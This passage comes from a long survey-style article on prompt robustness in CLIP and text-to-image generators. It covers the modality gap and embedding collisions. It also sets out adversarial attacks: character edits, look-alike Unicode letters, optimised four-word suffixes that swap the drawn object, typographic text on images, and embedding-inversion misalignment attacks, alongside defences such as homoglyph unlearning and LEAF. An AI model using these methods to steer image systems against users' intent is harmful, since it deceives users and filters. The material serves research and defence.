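They tested it on several models by adding random noise to the text embeddings. Closing the gap made the models' answers change less often, both in classifying pictures and in answering multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy without noise stayed the same. In some models the permitted shift was too small to help much, so Chowers and colleagues also tried a looser version that allows movement along directions in which the captions differ only a little. This reduced accuracy by less than 1% and made answers up to about 10% more stable.

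Rewording captions causes a different kind of error, one that isn't independent from caption to caption. Changing "a photo of a cat" to "an image of a cat" tends to move the embedding in much the same direction as changing "a photo of a dog" to "an image of a dog". The theory doesn't cover this case, but closing the gap still improved accuracy on questions with reworded answers.

Cruder ways to close the gap can reduce accuracy. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) tested CLIP and the related model SigLIP on five classification datasets. They found one direction that accounted for most of the gap and shifted every image embedding by a fixed amount along it. The shift changed 27% of the answers, because the class labels had different coordinates in that direction, and average accuracy fell from 60.71% to 58.65%. Subtracting the full average embedding of each modality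 instead raised accuracy by 2.47 points but made retrieval slightly worse. The claim that closing the gap doesn't reduce accuracy therefore holds for the careful method that Chowers and colleagues used, but not for every method.

Chowers and colleagues tested the repair on classification, question answering and retrieval, but not image generation. Stable Diffusion's generator takes in a sequence of text vectors rather than searching for the nearest caption. It was trained with those vectors where CLIP places them, so moving them might make its pictures worse. The repair is more relevant to tools that compare a finished picture with text, such as a safety filter that gives each picture the label with the nearest embedding.

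### Competing explanations of the gap

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the modality gap. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, blame the contrastive loss. They trained two image encoders on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. Both encoders received the same type of data and started with identical weights, so there was no gap at first. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost immediately.

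This doesn't fit well with the theory of Chowers and colleagues, which starts from two separate clusters. In their simulations, a gap that began at zero stayed at zero at every temperature. But Mager and colleagues saw a gap open from almost nothing, as did Liang and colleagues. The results may differ because these two groups trained real networks, while Chowers and colleagues moved the points freely. The two theorems may therefore be better at explaining why an existing gap persists than why a new one appears.

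Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, attribute the gap to a different cause, the collapse of text and image embeddings into two different flat subspaces that use only some of the available dimensions. They prove that without such a collapse, and with unlimited data, there is no gap at the lowest possible loss, even if each modality stays within a cone. They found signs of a collapse in CLIP. Chowers and colleagues object that in their simulations a gap formed without any collapse, and a complete collapse at the start led to no gap at the end. They disagree partly because Yi and colleagues describe the best possible solution, while Chowers and colleagues describe where training stops. Training can stop well short of the best solution because the loss is already close to zero when a gap remains.

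Another hypothesis is that the gap arises because captions contain less information than pictures. Chowers and colleagues tested a minimal case on paper, with two pictures that share one caption, and found that the loss was lowest when all three embeddings coincided. Shared captions therefore needn't cause a gap, although a case with three embeddings is weak evidence about millions of web captions.

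Mager and colleagues also propose training CLIP, which normally compares captions only with pictures, on some mismatched pairs made up of two captions or two pictures. When they trained CLIP further on MS-COCO in this way, the modality gap shrank, retrieval stayed about as good as with the standard loss, and classification improved on all four of their benchmarks. Comparing captions directly might also help keep a model from confusing concepts such as cats and dogs. The modality gap doesn't explain that confusion on its own, because it separates all captions from all pictures in much the same way.

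### When different texts get nearly the same embedding

A collision is a pair of inputs that people can tell apart but an encoder gives nearly the same embedding. If a generator received identical embeddings for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", it could not draw them differently.

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, searched for such pairs using what they call "erroneous agreement". If two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, that output must be wrong for at least one of them. Their system compared every possible pair of sentences from two large collections. Among the pairs that a separate language model, DistilRoBERTa, rated as different in meaning, it kept the 150 with the highest CLIP similarity. The search needed little computation because it never had to generate an image.

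The system then gave these pairs to GPT-4 and asked what kinds of mistake they had in common. GPT-4 found 14, including failures to represent negation, numbers, positions, and words such as "few" and "many". It also wrote 82 new pairs for each kind. For 12 of the 14 kinds, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.88.

Two prompts whose summary embeddings have a high cosine similarity may still produce correct pictures, because the vectors for their individual tokens may differ. Tong and colleagues therefore generated pictures for 100 of their pairs with Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which pairs came from the search. At least one picture was wrong in 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% of pairs made the same way but not selected for CLIP similarity. Near the threshold of 0.88, about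 65% of pairs failed. High CLIP similarity is therefore a useful but imperfect sign that a picture will be wrong.

Some of these failures can't be due to CLIP alone. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts they had already published as examples and tested them on DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 text encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is secret. About 70% failed on each. The prompts were hand-picked, so 70% is not an estimate of how often such prompts fail in general. Still, the result suggests that different encoders share some weaknesses, perhaps because they learned from similar data. The generators might also have trouble with counting and negation whichever encoder they use. When Tong and colleagues repeated the whole search on T5, they found eight kinds of mistake, including one about ambiguous pronouns that they had not seen in CLIP.

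CLIP can also give visibly different pictures similar embeddings. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found pairs of such pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. An automatic judge based on CLIP may therefore miss a difference that people notice at once.

These results are now mostly of historical interest for image generation. All the systems Tong and colleagues tested are at least three years old, and newer systems such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image do not use CLIP to process prompts.

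### Word order and matching colours to objects

Many collisions involve the same words in a different order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called ARO with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, a model has to choose between captions for a photograph, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another, the captions swap the properties of two objects, as in "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky". CLIP was right 62% of the time on swapped properties, 61% on verbs and 56% on positions, compared with 50% for guessing.

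Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this bag-of-words behaviour, because the model seems to treat a caption as an unordered collection of words. To find the cause, they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard retrieval tests, which require a model to match captions with photographs. Most models did almost as well as before. In an ordinary training batch, a photograph of a horse eating grass appears alongside captions about kitchens and buses, so the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify the right caption. The loss therefore does little to teach the model which one is eating the other.

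To address this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on batches that included captions with rearranged words and photographs that were similar to each other. The model then had to use word order to lower its loss, and it became much better at telling relations and properties apart.

It might seem that CLIP's text encoder discards the information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found otherwise. They used artificial scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. For each object they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the object's colour or other property from an embedding. Separately, they tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption for a picture over one with the properties swapped. Finally, they trained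 a single matrix to transform the text embeddings and repeated the matching test, leaving CLIP itself unchanged:

| Test scenes | Probe on pictures | Probe on texts | Matching with CLIP | Matching after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The probes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognize properties without linking them to objects, and a probe on those text embeddings still reached 0.85. The matrix is better evidence, because a linear transformation can't restore information that the text embeddings have lost. The matrix also helped with real photographs, raising accuracy on ARO's relation test from 0.63 to 0.82, about the same as the retrained model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

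CLIP gives "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" different text embeddings, but the difference between them doesn't line up with the difference between the embeddings of the two pictures. An image generator learns its own way to use the text vectors, so it could in principle pick up on a difference that barely affects their cosine similarity with a picture. Two prompts that CLIP's cosine similarity fails to separate may therefore still produce two correct pictures, and the only way to find out is to generate them.

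*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that part of the problem is the use of cosine similarity. It defines conditions that an ideal shared space should meet, and proves that a space can't meet them if it compares points on a sphere by cosine similarity. As an alternative, it keeps CLIP's similarity between each word of the caption and each patch of the image, and trains a small network to score the resulting grid.

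### Are newer encoders better?

Contrastive encoders have improved since CLIP, but they still have trouble with word order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP-style models score only slightly above chance on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match two captions with the same words in different orders to the right pictures. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that a new training method improved CLIP's results on the ARO benchmark by 21.9% for word order, 14.4% for relations and 5.8% for properties. The method also significantly improved the results of SigLIP, a newer contrastive encoder.

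Newer encoders can also react to order when they shouldn't. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) swapped the first two sentences of long picture descriptions, which usually changes the meaning very little. CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and an open reimplementation of CLIP all became worse at finding the right description for a picture. SigLIP 2, the newest of the four, fell the most, by 8.5%. The first sentence tends to summarize the picture, and these encoders seem to depend heavily on the summary coming first.

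CLIP-type encoders can overlook a word swap that turns a blue hat red, yet respond to one that leaves the scene unchanged, so "insensitive to word order" is too simple a description. An attacker could try to use either weakness. The tests on SigLIP and SigLIP 2 measured only how well the encoders match texts with pictures, so they don't show how a generator would handle the same sentences.

### What a plot of 400 prompts can show

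Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, compared prompts with the pictures they produce. They used ChatGPT to write 100 templates, such as "a {noun} is sitting on a bench in a park", and filled each with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" in turn to make 400 prompts. They embedded the prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and the pictures generated from them with CLIP's image encoder.

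They then plotted both sets with t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close. In the text plot, the four subjects were mixed together "chaotically". In the image plot, the cats, dogs, birds and people formed separate clusters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the text encoder gives weight to every word of a prompt, while the image encoder focuses on the main object. They interpret the contrast as a sign that the two spaces are misaligned, and based an attack on it.

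The text plot doesn't show that the encoder confuses cats with dogs. Suppose each text embedding were the sum of a part for the template and a smaller part for the subject. The nearest neighbours of "a cat is sitting on a bench in a park" would then be the same sentence with a dog, a bird or a person. A t-SNE plot would tend to show 100 small groups, each with one prompt per subject, and the colours would look jumbled if the points were coloured by subject. A simple classifier could still identify the subject of every embedding correctly.

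The neat clusters of cats and dogs in the image plot are strong evidence that the text encoder's output distinguished the two subjects, because Stable Diffusion generated the images from that output.

Yang and colleagues found that the distance between two prompts' text embeddings poorly predicts the distance between the pictures they produce. Two prompts can be close together because they share a template, yet produce pictures of different animals. Someone who searches for a misleading prompt using only distances between text embeddings may therefore find one with the right sentence structure but the wrong subject.

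In a t-SNE plot, the sizes of clusters and the distances between them often mean little, and the layout can change with the settings. Yang and colleagues partly avoided this by measuring distances in the original space for 12 of the prompts, made from three templates. Pictures of the same subject were again clearly closer together than pictures of different subjects. But 12 prompts are very few, and both the plots and the distances come from a single model released in 2022. For newer systems, it would be more informative to count how often a prompt's nearest neighbours share its subject, and to measure how accurately a probe can read the subject from the embedding.

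## Prompts that the encoder reads differently from people

An adversarial prompt is chosen to make the model draw something a reader of the prompt would not expect. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed two characters in a caption about a grizzly bear, turning "grizzly" into "griezly" and "grass" into "g?rass". A reader could still understand the caption, which kept the word "bear" intact, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a footballer.

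Some surprising pictures have more ordinary causes. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues let their search change any character, it sometimes turned "bear" into "beer", and the model drew beer, as a person would expect from the new text. The prompt "a photo of a bat" is ambiguous and could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so neither picture is a mistake.

A disguised request uses an unusual word that some readers would understand. If a prompt ends with "pollo" and the model draws a chicken, the text encoder has handled the Spanish word correctly. Whether a prompt fits this category depends on the reader, because someone who knows no Spanish might take "pollo" for nonsense. The most direct test would be to show people the prompt and ask what picture they expect. Attack studies usually use automatic rules instead, such as keeping the original noun or banning synonyms of the target.

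### Look-alike letters

The Latin A, the Greek Α and the Cyrillic А look the same in most fonts. Unicode, the standard that numbers characters, gives each a different number, so a computer treats them as unrelated. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) studies how such look-alikes, called homoglyphs, affect the generated images.

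For the prompt "A city in bright sunshine", OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew cities in various architectural styles. Replacing the first "A" with a Greek letter produced pictures of traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four looked like Athens. Replacing it with the Scandinavian "Å" produced pictures of cities by the water, much like Bergen or Trondheim. An attentive reader could spot the ring on the "Å", but hardly anyone would notice the Greek letter. Both changes were to the article, which normally has no bearing on where a city is.

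Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaved similarly, though the effect was sometimes weaker. To measure it, Struppek and colleagues wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects such as food and clothing. They generated pictures from each prompt with and without an added foreign letter, then calculated

$$\text{Relative Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\cos(\tilde x_i,z_i)-\cos(x_i,z_i)}{\cos(x_i,z_i)}$$

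For the prompt "A small town", $x_i$ is the embedding of a picture generated from the plain prompt, $\tilde x_i$ is the embedding of a picture generated from the version with a Greek letter, and $z_i$ is the embedding of the text "A small Greek town". A result of 0.5 means the letter raised the similarity to the Greek description by 50% on average. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, the Korean one strongly affected people, and the Arabic one affected all three groups of prompts. The Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall.

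In these measurements, the foreign letter stood alone between two words, where a reader would probably see it. The evidence for swaps that nobody would notice is mostly example pictures.

Struppek and colleagues trace the effect to CLIP's text encoder, which both models use. Their best evidence comes from changing a prompt's embedding instead of its text. They took the difference between CLIP's embeddings of Korean and Latin letters and added it to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures took on Korean features, just as they did when the prompt contained a Korean letter.

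CLIP probably learned this behavior from its training data, which consisted of 400 million captioned images from the internet. The captions were mostly in English, with occasional foreign characters. If captions with Greek letters often accompany pictures of Greece, a single Greek letter helps match a caption to its picture. Contrastive training rewards the use of any such clue, even one that people would ignore.

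A comparison with a multilingual version of CLIP supports this explanation. For each script, Struppek and colleagues tested whether words for its culture were closer to its letters, and Western words closer to Latin letters, in the embedding space. They express the strength of the association in standard deviations, on a scale that can't go above 2:

| Script | CLIP | Multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|
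| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five associations are statistically significant in CLIP, and none is significant in the multilingual version. Training on many languages may prevent the problem, but this comparison covers only embeddings, not pictures.

For existing models, Struppek and colleagues propose "homoglyph unlearning". They train a copy of the text encoder to give a prompt with a look-alike letter the same embedding that the original encoder gives the all-Latin version. They also train the copy to keep the original embeddings of ordinary prompts, so the generator needs no retraining. After 500 training steps, almost all of the measured bias was gone. Image quality hardly changed, with FID rising from 17.05 to 17.22.

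The copy learned to ignore only five look-alikes, while Unicode contains nearly 150,000 characters. A service could instead block non-Latin characters or convert them to Latin ones, but users could then no longer write names and places in their own scripts. Some users may also want the effect, because, as Struppek and colleagues point out, a letter from someone's own script can steer a model away from its Western defaults.

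### A suffix that replaces one object with another

A look-alike letter shifts the setting or style of a picture, but a few added words can change its subject. Yang and colleagues searched for four-word suffixes that would make Stable Diffusion draw, for example, a dog instead of a knife. They had found that distances between text embeddings say little about which object a picture will show, so they gave the search a target picture as well as a target caption:

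$$\max_{s}\;\cos(v_s,v_{\text{image}})+\lambda\cos(v_s,v_{\text{text}})$$

Here $v_s$ is CLIP's summary embedding of the original prompt with suffix s appended. The other two embeddings are of a picture of a dog and the caption "a photo of a dog". The weight λ sets how much the caption counts.

The search is hard because words are discrete. With 10,000 permitted words, there are 10¹⁶ possible four-word suffixes, too many to try. Gradient methods, which improve a solution in small steps, don't directly apply either, because a point halfway between the embeddings of two words usually corresponds to no word. Yang and colleagues adapted a gradient method. Their version needed access to CLIP but not to the generator, and it produced no images during the search.

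The experiment covered every ordered pair of five objects (car, dog, person, bird and knife), with 100 pictures for each of the 20 pairs. An attempt succeeded if an object detector found the target object in the picture but not the original.

| Addition to the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Four random words | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Suffix from the best rival method | 43.2% | 29.9% |
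| Suffix by Yang and colleagues | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Their suffix for the other model | 66.8% | 50.4% |

The last row shows that suffixes from version 1.4 succeeded 50.4% of the time on version 2.1, which uses a different CLIP encoder. The suffixes also worked with original objects that were not used in the search, but success rates varied. One kind of suffix succeeded 99% of the time on these objects, and another only 34%.

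CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so a suffix can't alter the vectors of the words before it. The generator still receives the same vector for "knife" as it would without the suffix, yet it usually draws no knife. The suffix's vectors presumably outweigh the "knife" vector in cross-attention.

Success was highest when the weight λ was about 0.1 and fell quickly above that, so the target picture was the more useful guide. This fits the earlier finding about distances between text embeddings.

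Many of the suffixes are less mysterious than a reader might think from the success rates, because they contain words related to the target. Yang and colleagues banned the 20 words closest to each target, but the search still found "buick" for a car and "chihuahua" and "terrier" for a dog. Anyone reading a prompt that ends in "chihuahua terrier" would expect a dog, but it is surprising that the knife disappears. These words could also explain some of the transfer, since any good encoder should connect "terrier" with dogs.

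The suffix that turned a car into a bird is a better example of a misreading. Each of its four words, added alone, still gave a picture of a car, and only the combination produced a bird. Yang and colleagues call all four words unrelated to birds. That is debatable, because they include "migration" and "reed", but few readers would expect the suffix to remove the car from the picture.

### Fewer successes under stricter rules

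Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, had much less success on the same Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used 100 descriptions of scenes, such as a dalmatian chasing a ball in a park, and ten targets that included a toucan, a pizza and a tractor. The target appeared in 25.7% of the pictures when they kept the nouns and replaced the other words, and in 17.9% when they added five words to the end. The unaltered prompts produced a target only 0.1% of the time.

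The two studies used different objects, automatic judges and lists of banned words, so these figures don't show which search method is better. Yang and colleagues also started from very short prompts such as "a photo of knife", which give the generator much less to draw than prompts that describe a whole scene.

Many of the successful prompts again contained disguised references, such as "deere" for a tractor, after the manufacturer John Deere, and "spitfire" for a warplane. CLIP has learned these associations from captions, and banning obvious synonyms doesn't remove them. A person who knows tractors might also understand "deere" at once.

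Zhang and colleagues also examined where in the model the attacks took effect. CLIP's text encoder placed some of the altered prompts in the target category. About 67% of these produced the target within ten attempts, compared with 22% of all the altered prompts, so the encoder's output predicts much of the result but not all of it. Among successful prompts with one added word, the researchers could recognise the target in the first cross-attention pattern 83.6% of the time, which means the wrong object was usually determined before it was clearly visible in the picture.

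### How one object pushes out another

An attacker who only wants to keep the desired object out of a picture has an easier task, because any wrong object will do. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* on 1,000 kinds of objects and animals. They kept the noun for the desired object and changed or added other words, while trying to keep the prompt fluent and close to its original meaning. An attack succeeded if a CLIP classifier no longer recognised the desired object in the picture.

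The attack method succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones, while random changes succeeded for 79.2% and 41.4%, respectively. Short prompts are evidently so easy to disrupt that an attacker hardly needs a search method.

The classifier probably inflates all of these figures. It chooses among 1,000 classes, many of them very similar, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that a standard CLIP model identified only 76.4% of real photographs from the same set of classes. Du and colleagues give no failure rate for unaltered prompts, so it's unclear how many pictures the classifier would have misclassified even without the changes. The 40-point difference between their method and random changes on long prompts is more convincing.

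Du and colleagues describe four patterns in the failures, and at least two of them seem to arise in the generator rather than in the text encoder. In one, an object takes over the picture if its outline forms quickly. When a prompt contained both "peafowl" and "mountain", the mountain disappeared. Du and colleagues then encoded the two words separately and joined the results, so that neither word could affect the other's embedding, but the mountain was still almost entirely missing.

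In another pattern, objects with similar outlines merge. The prompt "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a fish. To find out why, Du and colleagues had the model start drawing a salmon, then switched the prompt to a feather after a few steps. The model turned the salmon's rough outline into a feather, and the result was much the same as with both words in the prompt. When they switched to "magician", no magician appeared, presumably because the salmon's outline was too different from a magician's.

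A third pattern involves words with several meanings. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" changed the animal into a baseball bat. Many people would also read the prompt that way, so this suggests that the encoder uses context more than it suggests a misreading. More strangely, the word "traitor" turned a warthog into a military vehicle.

The remaining pattern concerns word order. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, but replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs. Du and colleagues attribute this to the position of the new word, but "footwear" also names the object, while "Dutch" only adds a detail. Their other test is fairer because it changed the order of a cat, a pistol and clogs within the phrase "a photo of A, B and C", which should describe the same three objects in any order.

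### Working backwards from a picture

A later study starts from a finished picture and looks for a prompt that contradicts it. Du, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*, had full access to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Their search tries to lower

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tau(e))\right\|^2\right]$$

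Here $x_t$ is the target picture with noise ε added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of that noise, given the text encoder's output τ(e) for the prompt. A low error means the prompt helps the generator recover the target picture. Developers lower the same kind of error in training by changing the generator, whereas Du and colleagues changed only the prompt.

Part of each prompt stayed fixed so that it would keep conflicting with the target picture. If the target were a photograph of a black cat, for example, the fixed part could describe a white cat. The search then chose the remaining words, excluding any on standard lists of offensive terms.

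On everyday scenes from MS-COCO, the prompts produced a picture similar enough to the target 57.9% of the time in one attempt and 77.2% of the time within four. If every prompt had the same 57.9% chance on each attempt, about 97% would succeed within four. The gap suggests that some prompts work reliably while others almost never do.

Du and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the limits of text embeddings, which can differ from how people understand a text. Their experiment can't isolate that cause. The search also used the generator's predictions, so it might have found a weakness in the encoder, the generator or the interaction between them. The success rate measures only whether the picture resembles the target. The fixed words ensure that such a picture conflicts with part of the prompt, but the words found by the search could still hint at the target.

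### Training the encoder to tolerate typing errors

The main defence against small spelling changes is to train the text encoder on them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call their version LEAF. It extends the idea behind homoglyph unlearning from a few chosen letters to changes anywhere in a caption:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{S_i'}\left\|f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\right\|^2$$

The original encoder $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ processes the correct caption $S_i$, and the new encoder $f_\theta$ processes an altered caption $S_i'$. Training searches for the single-character change that moves the altered caption's embedding furthest from the original embedding, then adjusts the new encoder to bring it back. Because the new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's embeddings, it can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without any change to the generator.

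Finding the most damaging change to every caption would take too long, so LEAF tests only a random sample of changes. It inserts or substitutes a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position where this does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. This takes about 3 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for two versions of an earlier attack, and gives nearly the same protection.

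LEAF also rejects changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, training would teach the encoder to give "bear" and "beer" the same embedding, creating a collision. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a CLIP model without the rule, after protecting its image encoder against small pixel changes. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, and the embeddings of different class names moved closer together. With the rule, accuracy fell to 72.6%.

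Replacing only the text encoder of a standard CLIP model made it better at classifying altered texts. The model sorted news stories into four topics by comparing each story with one picture per topic. The new encoder raised accuracy from 44.7% to 60.1% on stories with one harmful character change each. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.9% on unaltered stories and from 76.4% to 73.4% on ImageNet photographs.

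In the retrieval test, CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption. When two characters in the caption were altered, it ranked the right photograph first 30.7% of the time before training and 40.2% after. Both encoders in this test had extra training, so LEAF may not account for all of the improvement. Accuracy on unaltered captions fell slightly, from 49.1% to 48.7%. One larger model had a bigger drop on unaltered captions, from 60.6% to 56.0%.

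For image generation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the original and LEAF encoders separately, each with the changes that harmed it most. They then used CLIPScore to compare the pictures with the correct captions:

| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
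| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

With two changed characters, LEAF prevented about a third of the fall in both models, but an attacker can still do considerable damage. With one changed character, the gain for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was less than half a point, slightly smaller than the loss on correct captions.

Individual words are also easier to recover from LEAF's embeddings. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct captions from embeddings, they recovered 46.4% of the words with a LEAF-protected CLIP model and 34.4% with the original. The word order was still mostly wrong, which fits CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour.

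Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers easily defeated typing-error correctors for language models, which suggests that a spelling checker may not be a reliable, simpler alternative to LEAF. LEAF doesn't cover added or replaced words, because those often change a prompt's meaning, so it offers no tested protection against the suffixes that Yang and colleagues found.

### What carries over to newer encoders

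All the success rates above for image generation come from versions of Stable Diffusion with CLIP-type text encoders, and LEAF protects only encoders of that type. An attacker can't expect the same rates on newer systems that use language models as text encoders.

Some attacks seem to work more widely. Du and colleagues report that their 2023 prompts also affected DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, though DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP. Tong and colleagues searched T5 and found collisions there too, so they aren't limited to CLIP.

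Tests with ordinary changes of wording give less alarming results. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compared image models before and after small alterations to their prompts. FLUX-1.1-Pro's two average CLIPScores were almost the same, at 32.05 and 32.00. However, the test did not include a search for the most damaging alterations. The study's ranking of models is also hard to use, because the paper describes a high robustness score as a sign of sensitivity in one place and of stability in another.

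*MetaLogic* (2025) runs a harder test on FLUX.1 dev, which combines T5 with a CLIP encoder, and on DALL-E 3. It uses 800 pairs of prompts that are logically equivalent but worded differently. A simple example would be "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat". DALL-E 3 normally expands prompts before drawing, so the researchers told it to use each one exactly as written.

A better encoder should help more with look-alike letters than with the vanishing mountain. The results for multilingual CLIP suggest that look-alike letters will have less effect on encoders trained on many languages. The mountain disappeared even when the encoder had processed "mountain" and "peafowl" separately, so any improvement there would probably have to come from the generator.

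## Rendered text and uploaded images that steer the picture

Image models cannot reliably separate instructions from material that the user wants copied or kept. If someone asks for a street with a sign reading "dog", the same text encoder processes the sign's wording and the description of the street, so the model may also draw a dog. Someone who uploads a painting to borrow its style wants only the brushwork to carry over, but an uploaded picture can affect the generator much as a prompt does.

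### Writing that changes what CLIP recognizes

Researchers first noticed this problem in CLIP's image encoder. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that some units in CLIP respond to the same concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". Writing on an object can therefore change how CLIP classifies it. In an example reported by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls this a typographic attack and notes that it needs only pen and paper.

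To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues printed a short text eight times on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. The lettering changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels.

| Text on the photograph | Wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

"Meow" isn't the name of an animal, so CLIP must have linked the written word to cats rather than just matching the letters to a label. These rates don't apply to words in general, because Goh and colleagues searched for texts that worked well.

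CLIP probably learned to recognize writing because captions often repeat the words on a shop front or a book cover. As with look-alike letters, contrastive training does little to stop CLIP from relying on this clue, even when the writing is only a note stuck to an apple.

Text in an image doesn't always change how CLIP classifies it. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) added the word "bike" in small letters to a picture of a Ford Model T, and CLIP's confidence fell but its top answer stayed the same. The larger and more specific "mountain bike" did change the answer. For a picture of a garden spider with writing in its web, as in the children's book *Charlotte's Web*, CLIP chose the spider with 81% confidence.

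Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that in tests of 99 models that process both images and text, using the SCAM benchmark, writing on objects lowered accuracy by 26% on average. It also describes research that traced the effect in CLIP to certain attention heads (small parallel units within an attention layer) in the later layers of the image encoder. These heads copy information about the writing into the summary vector.

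*Dyslexify* (2025) pasted a wrong class name onto each photograph in a set with 100 classes, then trained a linear probe to identify the written class from CLIP's final layer. The probe was right more than 99% of the time in every model tested. A simple classifier can therefore separate the writing from everything else in the vector, which is useful for repairs. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds the attention heads responsible for encoding the writing without labelled examples, and suppresses them while the model runs.

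### Words for a sign that change the scene

In image generation, a similar problem can start with the prompt. Li and colleagues studied rendered text, the words a prompt asks the model to write inside the picture. In semantic leakage, these words also affect the rest of the picture. For example, one of the study's prompts describes a bus station with a large sign that says "A brown leather suitcase by the door." The suitcase should appear only as words on the sign, but a model may also draw one in the station.

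A model that can't write legibly would be a poor test subject, since it might draw a suitcase only because it failed to write the word. Li and colleagues therefore tried nine open models on 200 writing tasks and kept the four best: FLUX.2 dev, Qwen-Image, LongCat and Z-Image-Turbo. They added two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

The test used 72 prompt templates with a blank for the rendered text. Of these, 45 describe a scene with something to write on, such as a neon sign in a city, 21 ask for designs such as advertisements, and six ask for simple captioned pictures. Li and colleagues also wrote 60 harmless goals. Half are to change part of the picture, such as adding a dog or giving someone a red jacket, and half are to change the whole picture, such as moving the scene to a beach at sunset.

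They expressed each goal in three ways. For the dog, the rendered text could be "a dog in the scene", "there is a dog in this image" or "create a dog". Each version went into one template where the goal would fit naturally and one where it would fit less well. That made six requests per goal, or 360 per model.

### How to score leakage without counting the lettering

An automatic judge might mistake the word "dog" on a sign for a dog, as CLIP did with the iPod. To prevent this, Li and colleagues used text-recognition software to find the lettering, then blurred it. If the software could still recognize the words, they covered the area with its average colour.

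They then calculated three scores. Write r for the rendered text and $\bar I$ for the picture with its lettering hidden. The direct score is the CLIP similarity between the two:

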